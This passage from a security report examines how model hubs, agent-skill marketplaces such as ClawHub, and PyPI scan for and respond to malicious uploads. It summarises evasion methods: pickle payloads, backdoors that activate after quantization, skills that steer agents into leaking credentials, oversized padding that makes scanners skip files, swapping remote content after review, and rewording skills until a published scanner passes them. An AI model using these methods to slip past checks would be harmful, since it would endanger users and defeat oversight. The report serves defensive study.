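*DITTO* (2026) takes a similar approach, tracking the values that a pickle builds up as its instructions run so that it can assess each function call in context. This is meant to address a weakness in earlier scanners, which either raise many false alarms by flagging everything risky or unfamiliar, or miss attacks because they are more lenient.

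### A detector that learns

In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained a detector that needs no list of functions. It calculates what percentage of a pickle's instructions belong to each type. A machine-learning program then compares these percentages with those of files already labelled as good or malicious.

The researchers collected 648 good and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and labelled them by hand. In the test, the best version of their detector caught 87.5% of the malicious files and cleared 96.9% of the good ones. These percentages match 14 out of 16 malicious files and 126 out of 130 good ones, so missing one more malicious file would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

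The detector did much worse on unfamiliar files. When Ohayon and colleagues tested it on the PickleBall collection without retraining, it caught 93% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the safe ones. PickleScan caught 97% and cleared 93% on the same collection, but it had cleared none of the safe files in the researchers' own set. These differences suggest that the choice of test files matters as much as the choice of scanner, so a hub should test any scanner on a random sample of its own uploads before relying on it.

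Ohayon and colleagues compare the tools by F1, a score that combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of flagged files that are malicious. On the unfamiliar files, they report 81% for their detector, 76% for PickleBall and 87% for PickleScan. But their published detection rates imply an F1 of about 59% for their detector, because it would have raised about 100 false alarms while catching 76 malicious files. Their claim that it outperforms PickleBall on these files therefore looks doubtful.

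Both test collections also contained a much higher proportion of malware than a real hub does. At the prevalence that Zhao and colleagues found, a million files would include about 129 malicious ones. Based on its better set of results, the detector would catch about 113 of these and raise nearly 31,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 270 would be true.

The detector is still fast, taking less than a thousandth of a second per file, compared with about 0.17 seconds for PickleScan and 14 seconds for PickleBall. It also flagged all nine files in a set that other researchers had designed to evade existing scanners. A hub could use it to choose files for slower analysis, but should not use it to block or label uploads.

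### Formats that leave code out

A hub can avoid much of this work by getting people to use formats that cannot carry code, of which Safetensors is the best known. A scanner then only has to check that the header matches the data, which requires no judgement about anyone's intentions.

Many people still use pickle because it can save a whole model, including its design, in one step. Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that more than 55% of the models they examined used pickle or a closely related format. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded over 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face in two recent quarters. *DITTO* identified 9,544 pickle-based models across 10,023 popular repositories created over the previous year.

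A format's reputation can also change. Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as secure in 2024 because there was no known way to inject code into it. A year later, JFrog listed it among the formats that can run code while a model processes a request. The two assessments concern different stages. GGUF weights load as plain numbers, but the conversation template used during a request is a small program, and poorly written software may let it do more than arrange text.

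| What people upload | Can it run code? | What a scan can usefully check |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes, while loading | Which functions it imports and how it uses them |
| TensorFlow or Keras model | Sometimes, through custom code or operations | The custom code itself; its mere presence proves little |
| GGUF | The weights can't; a template can in careless software | The template, and any data outside the file's normal parts |
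| Safetensors | No | Whether the header matches the data |
| Python files beside the weights | Yes, if the user allows it | The code, and the settings that tell a library to load it |
| Dataset with a loading script | Yes, if the software permits it | The script and the configuration files |

A hub could encourage safer formats by ranking them higher or by offering to convert pickle files. It would have to convert them in a sealed environment, because opening a pickle file may run any code it contains. Safe loading settings on the user's computer add protection.

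### Hugging Face's scanners

Hugging Face uses several scanners. Its *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub scans every file whenever someone saves a change to a repository. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for known malware, and PickleScan checks imports. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to recognise dangerous model files.

Outside companies also supply scan results to Hugging Face. Protect AI's Guardian looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. JFrog joined in March 2025. Hugging Face says JFrog's scanner checks whether any code it finds in a model file is malicious. In October 2025, VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus programs, added its results to the pages for individual files (VirusTotal, 2025).

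Ordinary antivirus programs are not enough to detect malicious models. In Ohayon and colleagues' tests, ClamAV caught 4% of the malicious models in one collection and 27% in the other. VirusTotal caught about 8% in each, but the researchers only looked up each file's digital fingerprint, so it could recognise only files that someone had already submitted.

Adding more scanners does not always improve warnings. Suppose five scanners each wrongly flag 1% of good files and make their mistakes independently. If the hub warns users whenever any scanner flags a file, 4.9% of good files will get a warning. If it instead uses two scanners and requires both to flag a file, only 0.01% of good files will get one. But if those two scanners each catch 90% of malicious files, both will flag only 81% of them.

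Many scanners examine the same imports and make the same mistakes, so their results are not independent. They still sometimes disagree, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's own product does not, or vice versa. Hugging Face could have a person review popular files that get conflicting results, instead of leaving users to choose which scanner to believe.

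Hugging Face generally warns users about an unsafe file and lets them decide whether to use it. A file with no badge may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face says a scan can take up to a few minutes.

The wait was apparently longer for a fake Qwen2 language model in March 2026. According to a researcher's report, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the model had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet scanned the file. The repository had no real weights, and it held a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control.

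A language model is normally hundreds of megabytes or more, so a simple size check would have flagged this one. Hugging Face could also keep new files unavailable until the scanners finish, as ClawHub does with skills. A delay of a few minutes would bother few publishers, though the hub would need enough capacity to keep the queue short.

### The repository with no weights

In November 2026, the AI agent that posted a credential stealer disguised as a Llama model used several methods in its first repository. These included two malicious pickles and some Python files, according to ThreatRoundup's report on JFrog's investigation. The configuration made Hugging Face's library load the Python files if the user had agreed to run custom code.

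The account's second malicious model contained no weights, so there was no pickle file for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The danger was in the Python code, which would run before the library looked for any weights.

A scanner therefore has to examine the whole repository. It should read the configuration, find any Python files that the configuration causes a library to load, and analyse them as it would a package. Package scanners have been used on such code for years, so this is one of the easier lessons for a model hub to apply.

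The absence of weights is weak evidence by itself. Zhao and colleagues found that 133,058 of the 705,991 repositories in their study were empty apart from a description and a settings file. People reserve names or abandon projects before they upload any weights. A repository that claims to hold a model but contains only code is more unusual. Hugging Face could hold such repositories for a closer check, but it would first need to count how many honest projects fit that description.

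### Datasets, and the computers that scan them

Most datasets contain only text, pictures or tables. Some also include a loading script, a Python program that prepares the data for use. Zhao and colleagues found scripts in 6,578 of 176,386 datasets, or 3.7%, and judged nine of them malicious. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Another collected details of the user's computer and running programs and sent them to an outside server.

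Scripts are easier to scan than pickles because they are already readable code. A hub searching for malicious scripts can skip the 96% of datasets that contain no scripts, but it can't assume those datasets are harmless, because configuration files may also lead to code execution.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines in July 2026. The attacker used that access to steal credentials and reach several internal clusters.

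Scanners face the same risk because they open files from strangers. A hub should run each scan in a sealed environment that it deletes afterwards. The environment only needs to receive one upload and return one result, so it should have no passwords or access tokens and no route to the internet or other internal machines. Malicious code that breaks out of the scanner would then have little to steal.

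Isolation matters most when the hub runs an upload to see what happens, but even software that only reads files can contain bugs. Isolation should therefore cover every service that opens uploads automatically, including those that make previews, convert formats or count dataset rows. The July attack came through dataset processing, so an operator that isolated only its malware scanner would have left that route open.

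### How a model will behave

A file scan can find code, known malware and suspicious text, but it cannot show what a model will do when someone uses it. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, which the model combines with the user's request to calculate its answers, so there is no particular number a scanner could flag as meaning "help with fraud" or "recommend this malicious package".

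A model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. JFrog describes models that return an answer chosen by the attacker when they receive a particular input, but otherwise behave normally. A safetensors file can hold a backdoor without containing any code. Testers can ask a model thousands of questions and never enter the trigger.

Test results for one copy of a model may not hold for a converted copy. People often shrink a model by rounding its weights, and researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after their weights are rounded for the GGUF file format. A hub would have to test each version that users download, which multiplies the work because popular models have many converted copies.

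Scan labels should therefore describe what the scanner checked. Hugging Face's documentation describes a repository as "safe" again once its owner has removed the suspicious file. "No malicious code found", with the date and the names of the scanners, would be more accurate. That label could be accurate even for an abliterated model or an image model trained to undress people, because it would not describe the model's behaviour.

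## Scanning agent skills

An agent skill is harder to scan than a package because its harmful part may be an ordinary written instruction, and following the same instruction can be useful in one task and theft in another.

Etteib and colleagues found a skill that offered to prepare a software project for release. It told the agent to upload the project's configuration files to "team shared storage" without asking for confirmation. Real release tools do much the same, but this skill was malicious because it collected every file likely to hold a password or key, and the storage belonged to the attacker.

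A scanner that searches for suspicious words raises many false alarms. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) tested SkillSpector, NVIDIA's free skill scanner, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of agent settings, with its optional language model switched off. SkillSpector produced 276 warnings of high or critical severity. Alfred and Bob read them all, found nothing malicious and counted 269 as plain mistakes. Some of the flagged skills quoted "ignore previous instructions" only to tell the agent to disregard it. The scanner stopped nine of the ten malicious skills they planted, but a hub that blocked everything it flagged would lose many good skills.

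Existing defences against prompt injection don't transfer well to skills. Many separate the user's trusted instructions from untrusted material, such as a web page, and look for commands in that material. A skill consists of a stranger's commands that the agent is supposed to follow, so a hostile command doesn't stand out. When Etteib and colleagues tried an existing detector of this kind on skills, it did little better than guessing.

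### How ClawHub checks a skill

OpenClaw announced ClawHub's first scanning procedure in February 2026, after the ClawHavoc campaign. When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub packs its files into a ZIP archive together with the publisher's details and the version history. It computes the archive's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the archive changes, and looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed that archive, ClawHub gets the result immediately. Otherwise, it uploads the archive for a new scan.

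The lookup mostly saves repeated work. The archive includes the publisher's details, so the same malicious files uploaded from a second account have a different fingerprint, and the scan itself has to detect them.

VirusTotal's antivirus engines look for known malware in the files. A language model, which VirusTotal calls Code Insight, then reads SKILL.md and any scripts or documents it refers to. It summarises what the skill does, including whether it downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data or contains text that could push an agent into something unsafe. Under the February procedure, its verdict had these effects:

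- *Benign*: ClawHub approved the skill automatically.
- *Suspicious*: ClawHub added a warning but left the skill available.
- *Malicious*: ClawHub blocked downloads at once.

In February, ClawHub published each skill before scanning it, so a user could install it before the verdict arrived. ClawHub now holds new versions until the checks finish. The February procedure also included a daily rescan of every active skill. This helps when VirusTotal becomes able to detect malware it had missed, but rescanning unchanged instructions may repeat the same mistake. OpenClaw warned from the start that an instruction in plain language would not trigger a virus signature.

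By early March, ClawHub was also using its own reviewer, ClawScan. It uses a language model to check whether a skill's files, its declared permissions and the other scanners' findings are consistent with each other. A skill that needs a password is acceptable if its description explains why and the request is proportionate to the task.

*Claw Secure Auditor* (2026), a skill on ClawHub, offered to check other skills for danger. Its description promised VirusTotal checks and asked for an API key, but its script only searched local files for patterns and exempted itself. ClawScan rated the skill suspicious with high confidence. The problem was a mismatch between the description and the code, which would not have given an antivirus program grounds to flag the skill.

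ClawHub later replaced its three verdicts with six statuses:

| Status | Meaning for the user |
|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found nothing above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first; the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | Take extra care, because the audit found a serious concern |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audit has not finished |
| Error | The audit could not finish |

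A separate risk level, from low to high, describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts to the user's account may have medium risk and the status "Review" without being malicious. This is better than a single scale, with which ClawHub would have to either call a powerful skill dangerous or hide its power.

The scanners behind the status have changed too. In June 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's own risk analysis, and treated VirusTotal as supporting evidence. By late November, it had dropped VirusTotal and added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that looks for known attack patterns in instructions. A.I.G supplies evidence to ClawScan and cannot block a skill by itself.

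A.I.G cannot yet inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent releases a fix. Rejecting files that can't be inspected is a sound rule for any scanner, and honest authors can easily comply by including the readable source instead.

If ClawHub blocks a version of a skill as malicious, the publisher can download the stored scan results, correct the skill and upload it under a new version number. In severe cases, ClawHub may also hide the publisher's future uploads until someone reviews them. OpenClaw has released ClawScan as open-source software (*ClawScan*, 2026), so publishers can scan a skill before uploading it. Attackers can also use it to test a skill and reword it until it passes. A hub that publishes its scanner should therefore keep some checks private, or at least watch for publishers who repeatedly submit small variations of a blocked skill.

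### Scanners that rarely agree

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports scan results for 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. They work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, which gives them unusually good data and some interest in how the results reflect on their employers. ClawScan had judged 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious.

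Three scanners supplied evidence for those verdicts. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7%, and static analysis, which searches text and code for fixed patterns, 6.6%. Of the skills that were flagged, 82% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged just 468.

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each scanner inspects. Antivirus engines look for malware in the bundled files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power or conceal what it will do. Their explanation is plausible, but their most striking evidence for it is weak. They report that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, but their data contain no SkillSpector result for the other 192. SkillSpector therefore flagged every malicious skill it is known to have checked.

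Their figures also show that the type of warning reveals little about whether a skill is suspicious. SkillSpector warned about data leaving the user's computer in about 3% of the skills that ClawScan judged clean and 4% of those it judged suspicious. Users often want a skill to send data elsewhere, for example to post summaries of their email to a chat channel.

Agreement between scanners cannot show which of them is right. For that, somebody has to read the skills.

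### The human check by Xiong and Zhang

In September 2026, Xiong and Zhang published the first audit that compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Of the 65,175 skills listed in June, 61,990 had a usable result from all three scanners: ClawHub's language model, its static analysis and VirusTotal. For 23,702 of these (38%), at least one scanner flagged the skill and another did not. The language model alone accounted for 15,874 of these disagreements. Only 446 skills were flagged by all three scanners.

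Xiong and Zhang counted a skill as flagged if a scanner labelled it suspicious or malicious, and nearly all the flags were for suspicious skills. The language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

Xiong and Zhang used only skills whose latest version matched, file by file, an archive frozen on 20 March, so that the human reviewers would see exactly the version the scanners had seen. This left 276 skills. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them. They drew 180 for review, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, including every combination of flags, and weighted the results to represent all 276.

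Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, judged the 180 skills separately without seeing the scanners' results. They asked whether each skill raised a definite concern that a person should look into, such as one about privacy or money. Being powerful did not count as a concern if the skill's purpose, disclosure and safeguards seemed adequate. After discussing their disagreements, they decided that 69 skills needed review and 111 did not.

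| Scanner | Precision: share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with | Sensitivity: share of skills needing review that it flagged | Specificity: share of the other skills that it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.40% (56–78%) | 61.06% (53–70%) | 81.28% (76–87%) |
| Static analysis | 74.84% (57–92%) | 21.67% (17–27%) | 95.38% (92–99%) |
| VirusTotal | 50.74% (39–63%) | 25.11% (19–31%) | 84.54% (81–88%) |

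The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The precision intervals for the language model and static analysis overlap too much to tell from this audit which is more precise.

The rates imply that about 39% of the pool needed review, so flagging skills at random would give a precision of about 39%. VirusTotal's precision was 51%, and the bottom of its range is no better than chance. The reviewers were looking for a much wider set of problems than the known malware that antivirus engines detect, so this result is weaker evidence against VirusTotal than it seems.

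Combining the scanners would not have helped much. If ClawHub had acted on a flag from any of the three, it would have caught about 65% of the skills that needed review, compared with 61% for the language model alone. Across the pool, the other two scanners added about 25 flags, of which four or five were correct. The reviewers' judgements imply that 24% of the skills no scanner flagged also needed review.

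The audit's rates come from 276 skills, less than half a percent of the registry. The selection favours skills that nobody had updated since March, so newer or busier skills may give different results. A flag in the audit means "needs review", so the audit cannot show how much malware the language model misses, and a sensitivity of 61% does not mean that it misses 39%. ClawHub has since changed its scanners and would need to repeat the test to know how the current ones perform.

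ClawHub could run such a test regularly with modest effort. Two people judged 180 skills for this test, and OpenClaw could sample from the whole registry because it has the exact version of every skill.

### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills range from about 0.1% to nearly half. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) started from the marketplaces' own scan results in March 2026, which flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory, another catalogue of skills kept on GitHub.

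Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, reached a far lower figure. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two other catalogues, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and narrowed them down in stages:

1. Pattern searches and a language model picked out 4,287 skills (4.4%) that resembled known attacks.
2. Liu and colleagues ran these in sealed environments with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what each skill did. Of the 4,287, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
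3. Two researchers read the code and the records for all 762. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

Most of the gap arises because the marketplaces report the skills flagged by a first search, while Liu and colleagues report only those that people then confirmed. Their first search flagged 27 times as many skills as they confirmed. They also required signs of intentional abuse, whereas a marketplace may flag a skill for handling a password carelessly or being able to do more than its description states.

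False alarms alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose 0.16% of skills are malicious and a scanner detects malware with the same sensitivity and specificity that ClawHub's language model had for skills needing review. By the formula for false alarms, only about one in 190 flags would be correct.

Much of the difference in flag rates between marketplaces also comes from the scanners they use. When Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same Cisco scanner on two of them, it flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh. The gap was wider when they used a language model, at 38.8% and 27.3%. ClawHub's skills may really be somewhat riskier, since 44% contain a script, compared with 12–16% elsewhere. But the difference is much smaller than the marketplaces' own figures suggest.

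VirusTotal failed 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in March but flagged only about 8% in late May. The skills are unlikely to have improved that much in under three months. The drop more likely came from a change in how ClawHub turned VirusTotal's findings into a status.

The 157 confirmed cases are probably an undercount. The first search may have missed malicious skills, and each test run lasted at most a minute, so a skill that waited longer or acted only on certain requests could have passed. One attacker was responsible for 54% of the confirmed skills, so a single campaign can double the total. The collection also predates ClawHavoc and did not include ClawHub.

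Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined ClawHub itself for the security company Snyk in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. They scanned 3,984 skills in early February and found at least one critical problem in 13.4%. They confirmed that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious before they ran out of time to review the rest.

| Study | Skills | Share flagged | Share that people confirmed as malicious |
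|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues, from marketplaces' own results | ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory | 46.8%, 23% and 6% | Not checked |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 38.1%, nearly all "suspicious" | Not published |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 13.4% with a critical problem | 1.9%, with many flags unread |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4.4% | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 0.27% | 0.10% |

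The confirmed shares are minimums, because nobody read the skills that the scanners had passed. The true share also rises during a campaign and falls when the hub removes malicious skills. Even so, the confirmed shares are hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly half of ClawHub is malicious. A marketplace that publishes such a number scares users away from good skills without helping them find the bad ones.

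### Checking a skill against its project

Many skills belong to a larger software project on GitHub, and the rest of the project may show why a skill needs a password or runs commands. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many warnings this context would resolve. They randomly selected 3,000 skills that both the Cisco scanner and their own language model had rated as high risk, and could download the projects for 2,887 of them.

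A language model then compared each skill with its project. It received up to 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's README file, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the skill and project served the same purpose and whether the project looked malicious. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about a cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the system could reuse parts of earlier requests. Checking a hub with 100,000 skills would cost roughly $200 to $1,000.

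Reviewers could save a lot of time, but the test does not prove that the other 2,872 skills were safe. Two researchers checked 20 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. With a sample that small, as many as 15% of the projects could still be malicious.

An attacker can also make a skill fit its project. The person behind the fake Paperclip skills copied the entire real project, so the skills matched the documentation and code around them, and comparing them would not have revealed the fake. A hub should use project context to decide which alarms people read first, and should also check who owns the project.

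ClawHub can benefit only partly from this test. Holzbauer and colleagues excluded its skills because ClawHub stores uploaded copies without a GitHub project around them. ClawHub could ask authors to link to their source and check that the uploaded files match it. This would make the comparison possible for skills whose authors agree.

### Reading the sentences an agent will follow

A language model can read a whole skill, but it can easily miss a hostile sentence among pages of normal instructions. Etteib and colleagues built a detector, Locate-and-Judge, that first finds the sentences an agent is most likely to act on. It finds them using attention, the weights a language model gives to different parts of a text as it generates the next word.

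The detector splits a skill into pieces such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A very small language model reads the whole skill, and the detector adds up the attention each piece receives. It passes the five highest-scoring pieces, with a little surrounding text, to a stronger model that decides whether any of them is malicious. The reasoning is that an agent must attend to an instruction before following it, so an attacker can't easily make the instruction both effective and inconspicuous.

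Etteib and colleagues used it on 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. The stronger model cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 if it had read every skill in full. Neither figure includes the reviewers' time, which matters much more. Two people each reviewed the same 359 flagged skills, which would take 120 hours in total at ten minutes per skill.

The reviewers sorted the 359 skills into 131 malicious skills, 80 security tools, 27 false alarms, and 121 they could not settle. The published precision of 83% counts only the malicious skills and the false alarms. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359. Both figures are correct, but a hub planning its staffing should use the lower one, because somebody has to read the unsettled skills too.

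More surprisingly, Locate-and-Judge found more malware while reading less text. It caught 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the same strong model caught 81 when it read them in full. The difference came from attacks hidden inside useful skills, of which Locate-and-Judge caught 68 of 82 and the full reading caught 37. The full reading was better at spotting short installation commands, which the detector sometimes failed to separate from the surrounding text. Running both methods on a collection of this size would cost a hub about $110, so there is little reason to use only one.

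Nobody knows how many malicious skills both methods missed. In a laboratory test with 21 skills containing planted attacks, Locate-and-Judge caught 11 and raised no false alarms. It usually selected the hostile sentence, but the stronger model then often judged that sentence harmless. Better models may reduce that error, but some sentences will remain ambiguous without the user's request.

### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

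Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that had survived on ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were already screening uploads. It reported five in June.

Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a financial charting service. As in ClawHavoc, they listed a fake prerequisite, which linked to a text-sharing page with a command that installed a data-stealing program on Macs. In mid-May one had the status "Pass" and the other had no verdict, although hundreds of earlier skills had used the same trick. ClawHub could have searched its catalogue for skills with instructions to copy a command from a text-sharing site, and sent the few legitimate ones to a reviewer.

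A third skill, omnicogg, hid a malicious command near the beginning of a README file and followed it with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal reported nothing wrong. A skill doesn't need a 22-megabyte text file, so a size limit would have blocked omnicogg without any analysis. ClawHub also needed someone to act on published research, because JFrog had described the skill publicly in March and it was still available two months later.

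The other two skills contained no malware. Money-radar recommended banks and brokers, but it fetched its list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and told the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. Letssendit had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator could buy the token cheaply before giving any to the agents, and later sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

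These two skills are difficult for a scanner because they did roughly what their instructions described. The hub's rules must determine whether money-radar is unacceptable, which depends on whether the user knows about the commission. A language model could still have flagged the commission by checking who profits from each recommendation.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The cases show which simple checks were missing, but five are too few to estimate how often ClawHub's scanners fail.

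### Content that changes after the check

The owners of the text-sharing page and money-radar's product list could also change them at any time without editing the skill on ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, and 21% of those they had confirmed as malicious, used outside content that could control an agent's behaviour.

Legitimate services use the same design. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, told agents to check the website regularly and replace their copy of the skill whenever a new version appeared. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that whoever controls the website could send new instructions to all its users, whom they put at 1.5 million.

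Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill through review and then changed what the skill delivered. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

A catalogue that only links to skills on GitHub also faces the problem of abandoned account names. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven projects that a stranger could take over by registering the owner's old account name. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory listed 121 skills from these projects, one with more than 2,000 downloads. The researchers kept the old names reserved to prevent takeovers. ClawHub avoids most of this risk because it distributes its own copies of skills.

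Daily rescans that examine only a skill's stored files miss changes to the pages it links to. A hub could also check every linked page for changes each day, but an attacker can show the scanner a clean page and everyone else a different one. Requiring the skill to contain all its instructions is safer. When a skill has to download a program, its author could include the program's fingerprint so that the agent can refuse a file that has changed.

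Some skills need live information, such as a weather skill that fetches today's forecast or a news skill that reads pages its author doesn't control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetch such material, which could contain hostile instructions. Banning these skills would remove many useful ones, so the hub should instead tell users which skills depend on live material.

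### What a scan badge should show

*Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, November 2026) described a malicious skill on skills.sh with three security audits marked "PASS", which left users little reason to inspect the skill themselves.

Like the label on a model file, a skill's badge should describe what the scanners checked:

| Information | Why the user needs it |
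|---|---|
| The version number and fingerprint | A result for one version does not apply to the next |
| The name and version of each scanner, including the language model | Scanners look for different things and change over time |
| The date of the check | A recent check can recognise malware that an older one missed |
| The result from each scanner, with a reason | A concern about a powerful tool differs from a match with known malware |
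| Files and web pages that no scanner examined | An attack may be in the unread part |
| Whether anyone ran the skill, and with which agent | Instructions can have different effects on different models |

ClawHub already provides much of this. Its result for Claw Secure Auditor gave the skill's version, the time of the check, the language model used, the verdict, the confidence level and the reason. ClawHub also discloses that ClawScan does not run the skill. However, the page for users leaves out low-confidence findings. This keeps the page readable, but the badge should at least mention that such findings exist.

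Most people will read only one line of a scan report, so that line has to be accurate on its own. For a skill that fetches a product list, it could read "Version 1.4, checked 3 December: no known malware found; relies on one outside page that can change." The line could link to the full report. If a scanner failed or skipped a file, the hub should say so in that line, and it should never show an unfinished check in the same colour as a clean one.

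Xiong and Zhang recommend showing each scanner's results separately instead of merging them into one authoritative mark. That is right for the detailed page, but three conflicting marks beside every skill would leave users to decide which result is right when the hub can't. The hub should choose the short verdict shown beside each skill, explain how it reached that verdict, and publish how often human reviewers agree with its verdicts.

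An agent that installs skills by itself needs the same information in machine-readable form. Its installer could then reject any version whose fingerprint differs from the one on the badge, and prompt the user before installing a skill that depends on an outside page.

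## Handling reports, removing uploads and dealing with copies

Scanners miss some dangerous uploads, so every hub also depends on people to notice and report them. The harm an upload does after a report depends on how fast the hub stops further installs and how many copies exist elsewhere.

### How PyPI handles a report

People used to report malware to PyPI by email. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) announced a "Report project as malware" button on each project's page. Only logged-in users can see it, so PyPI can trace anyone who abuses it. The reporter gives a reason and links to the file or lines of code that show the problem. PyPI also began testing an API that lets researchers' software submit reports.

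The link takes an administrator straight to the evidence. According to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the year from August 2023, administrators resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours and spent less than a minute on more than 95% of those. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone opened the report. PyPI had no team on duty around the clock, and one report from the July 4 holiday weekend was left for just over four days.

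The button also bypasses the project's maintainers. That would have helped with axios, where the attacker used the stolen account to delete warnings from the project's GitHub page.

Until August 2024, a PyPI administrator's main remedy for a confirmed report was to delete the whole project and often ban its name. PyPI can rarely undo a deletion, so administrators had to be sure before they acted. People could keep installing the package while administrators checked.

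PyPI then added quarantine, which stops people from installing a project but doesn't delete it. Installers first look up a project's files in PyPI's index. Quarantine removes the project from that index and prevents the owner from changing the project. Administrators later restore or delete it.

An older feature, yanking, was too weak for this purpose. When an owner yanks a faulty release, installers normally skip it but still install it for anyone who requests that exact version.

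Quarantine can be faster than deletion because administrators can easily reverse a mistake. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes an interface simple enough to use from a phone at night or on holiday. An administrator can quarantine a suspicious project and study it the next morning.

PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024, and deleted all but one. The remaining project contained obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read, and PyPI's rules forbid it. PyPI restored the project after contacting the owner, who fixed the code.

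After a decision, PyPI may email the reporter. If the malware was in a widely used package, a public advisory follows, with an identifier such as PYSEC-2026-2. Companies can use the advisory to check whether they installed an affected version.

### Automatic quarantine

Quarantine still depended on an administrator being awake, so PyPI planned to let some outside researchers trigger it. These trusted reporters had already been sending malware reports through the API, and PyPI gives their reports extra weight.

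Under the December 2024 proposal, PyPI would automatically quarantine a project if two trusted reporters, or one trusted reporter and one ordinary user, reported it. Further reports from ordinary users would not count, so fake accounts alone could not take down a rival's project. PyPI had automatic quarantine working by March 2026, though its rule may differ from the proposed one.

Such a system relies on few people. Of the 76 reporters in PyPI's review, three had each submitted more than 200 reports and five others between 10 and 99. If two of the busiest reporters are on holiday in the same week, a rule that needs two trusted reports may not work when it is needed. A new agent hub would have to recruit several researchers, preferably in different time zones, before it could copy PyPI's rule.

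### LiteLLM and the cost of each minute

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a common way to call many language models. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of it on PyPI. They did the same to telnyx, a telecommunications company's library. The malware searched infected machines for credentials and sent them to the attackers.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the two attacks, the first report about LiteLLM arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes later. The total exposure time was 2 hours 32 minutes (the two intervals are rounded). In that time, people and build systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, and 13 users reported them through the button.

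An operator can estimate such a number in advance:

**malicious downloads = installs per minute × minutes exposed × share of installs that take the latest version**

LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. At PyPI's figure of 1,700 a minute, there would be 258,400 installs in 152 minutes. If 40–50% of those were of the latest version, about 103,000 to 129,000 were malicious, which is consistent with the 119,000 that PyPI counted.

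The fit is not independent confirmation, because PyPI worked out the 40–50% from the download count in the first place. The formula is still useful for estimating what a faster or slower response would have done:

| Exposure time | All LiteLLM installs | Malicious downloads at 40–50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 51,000 | 20,000–26,000 |
| 1 hour 19 minutes (quarantine at the first report) | 134,000 | 54,000–67,000 |
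| 2 hours 32 minutes (actual) | 258,000 | 103,000–129,000 |
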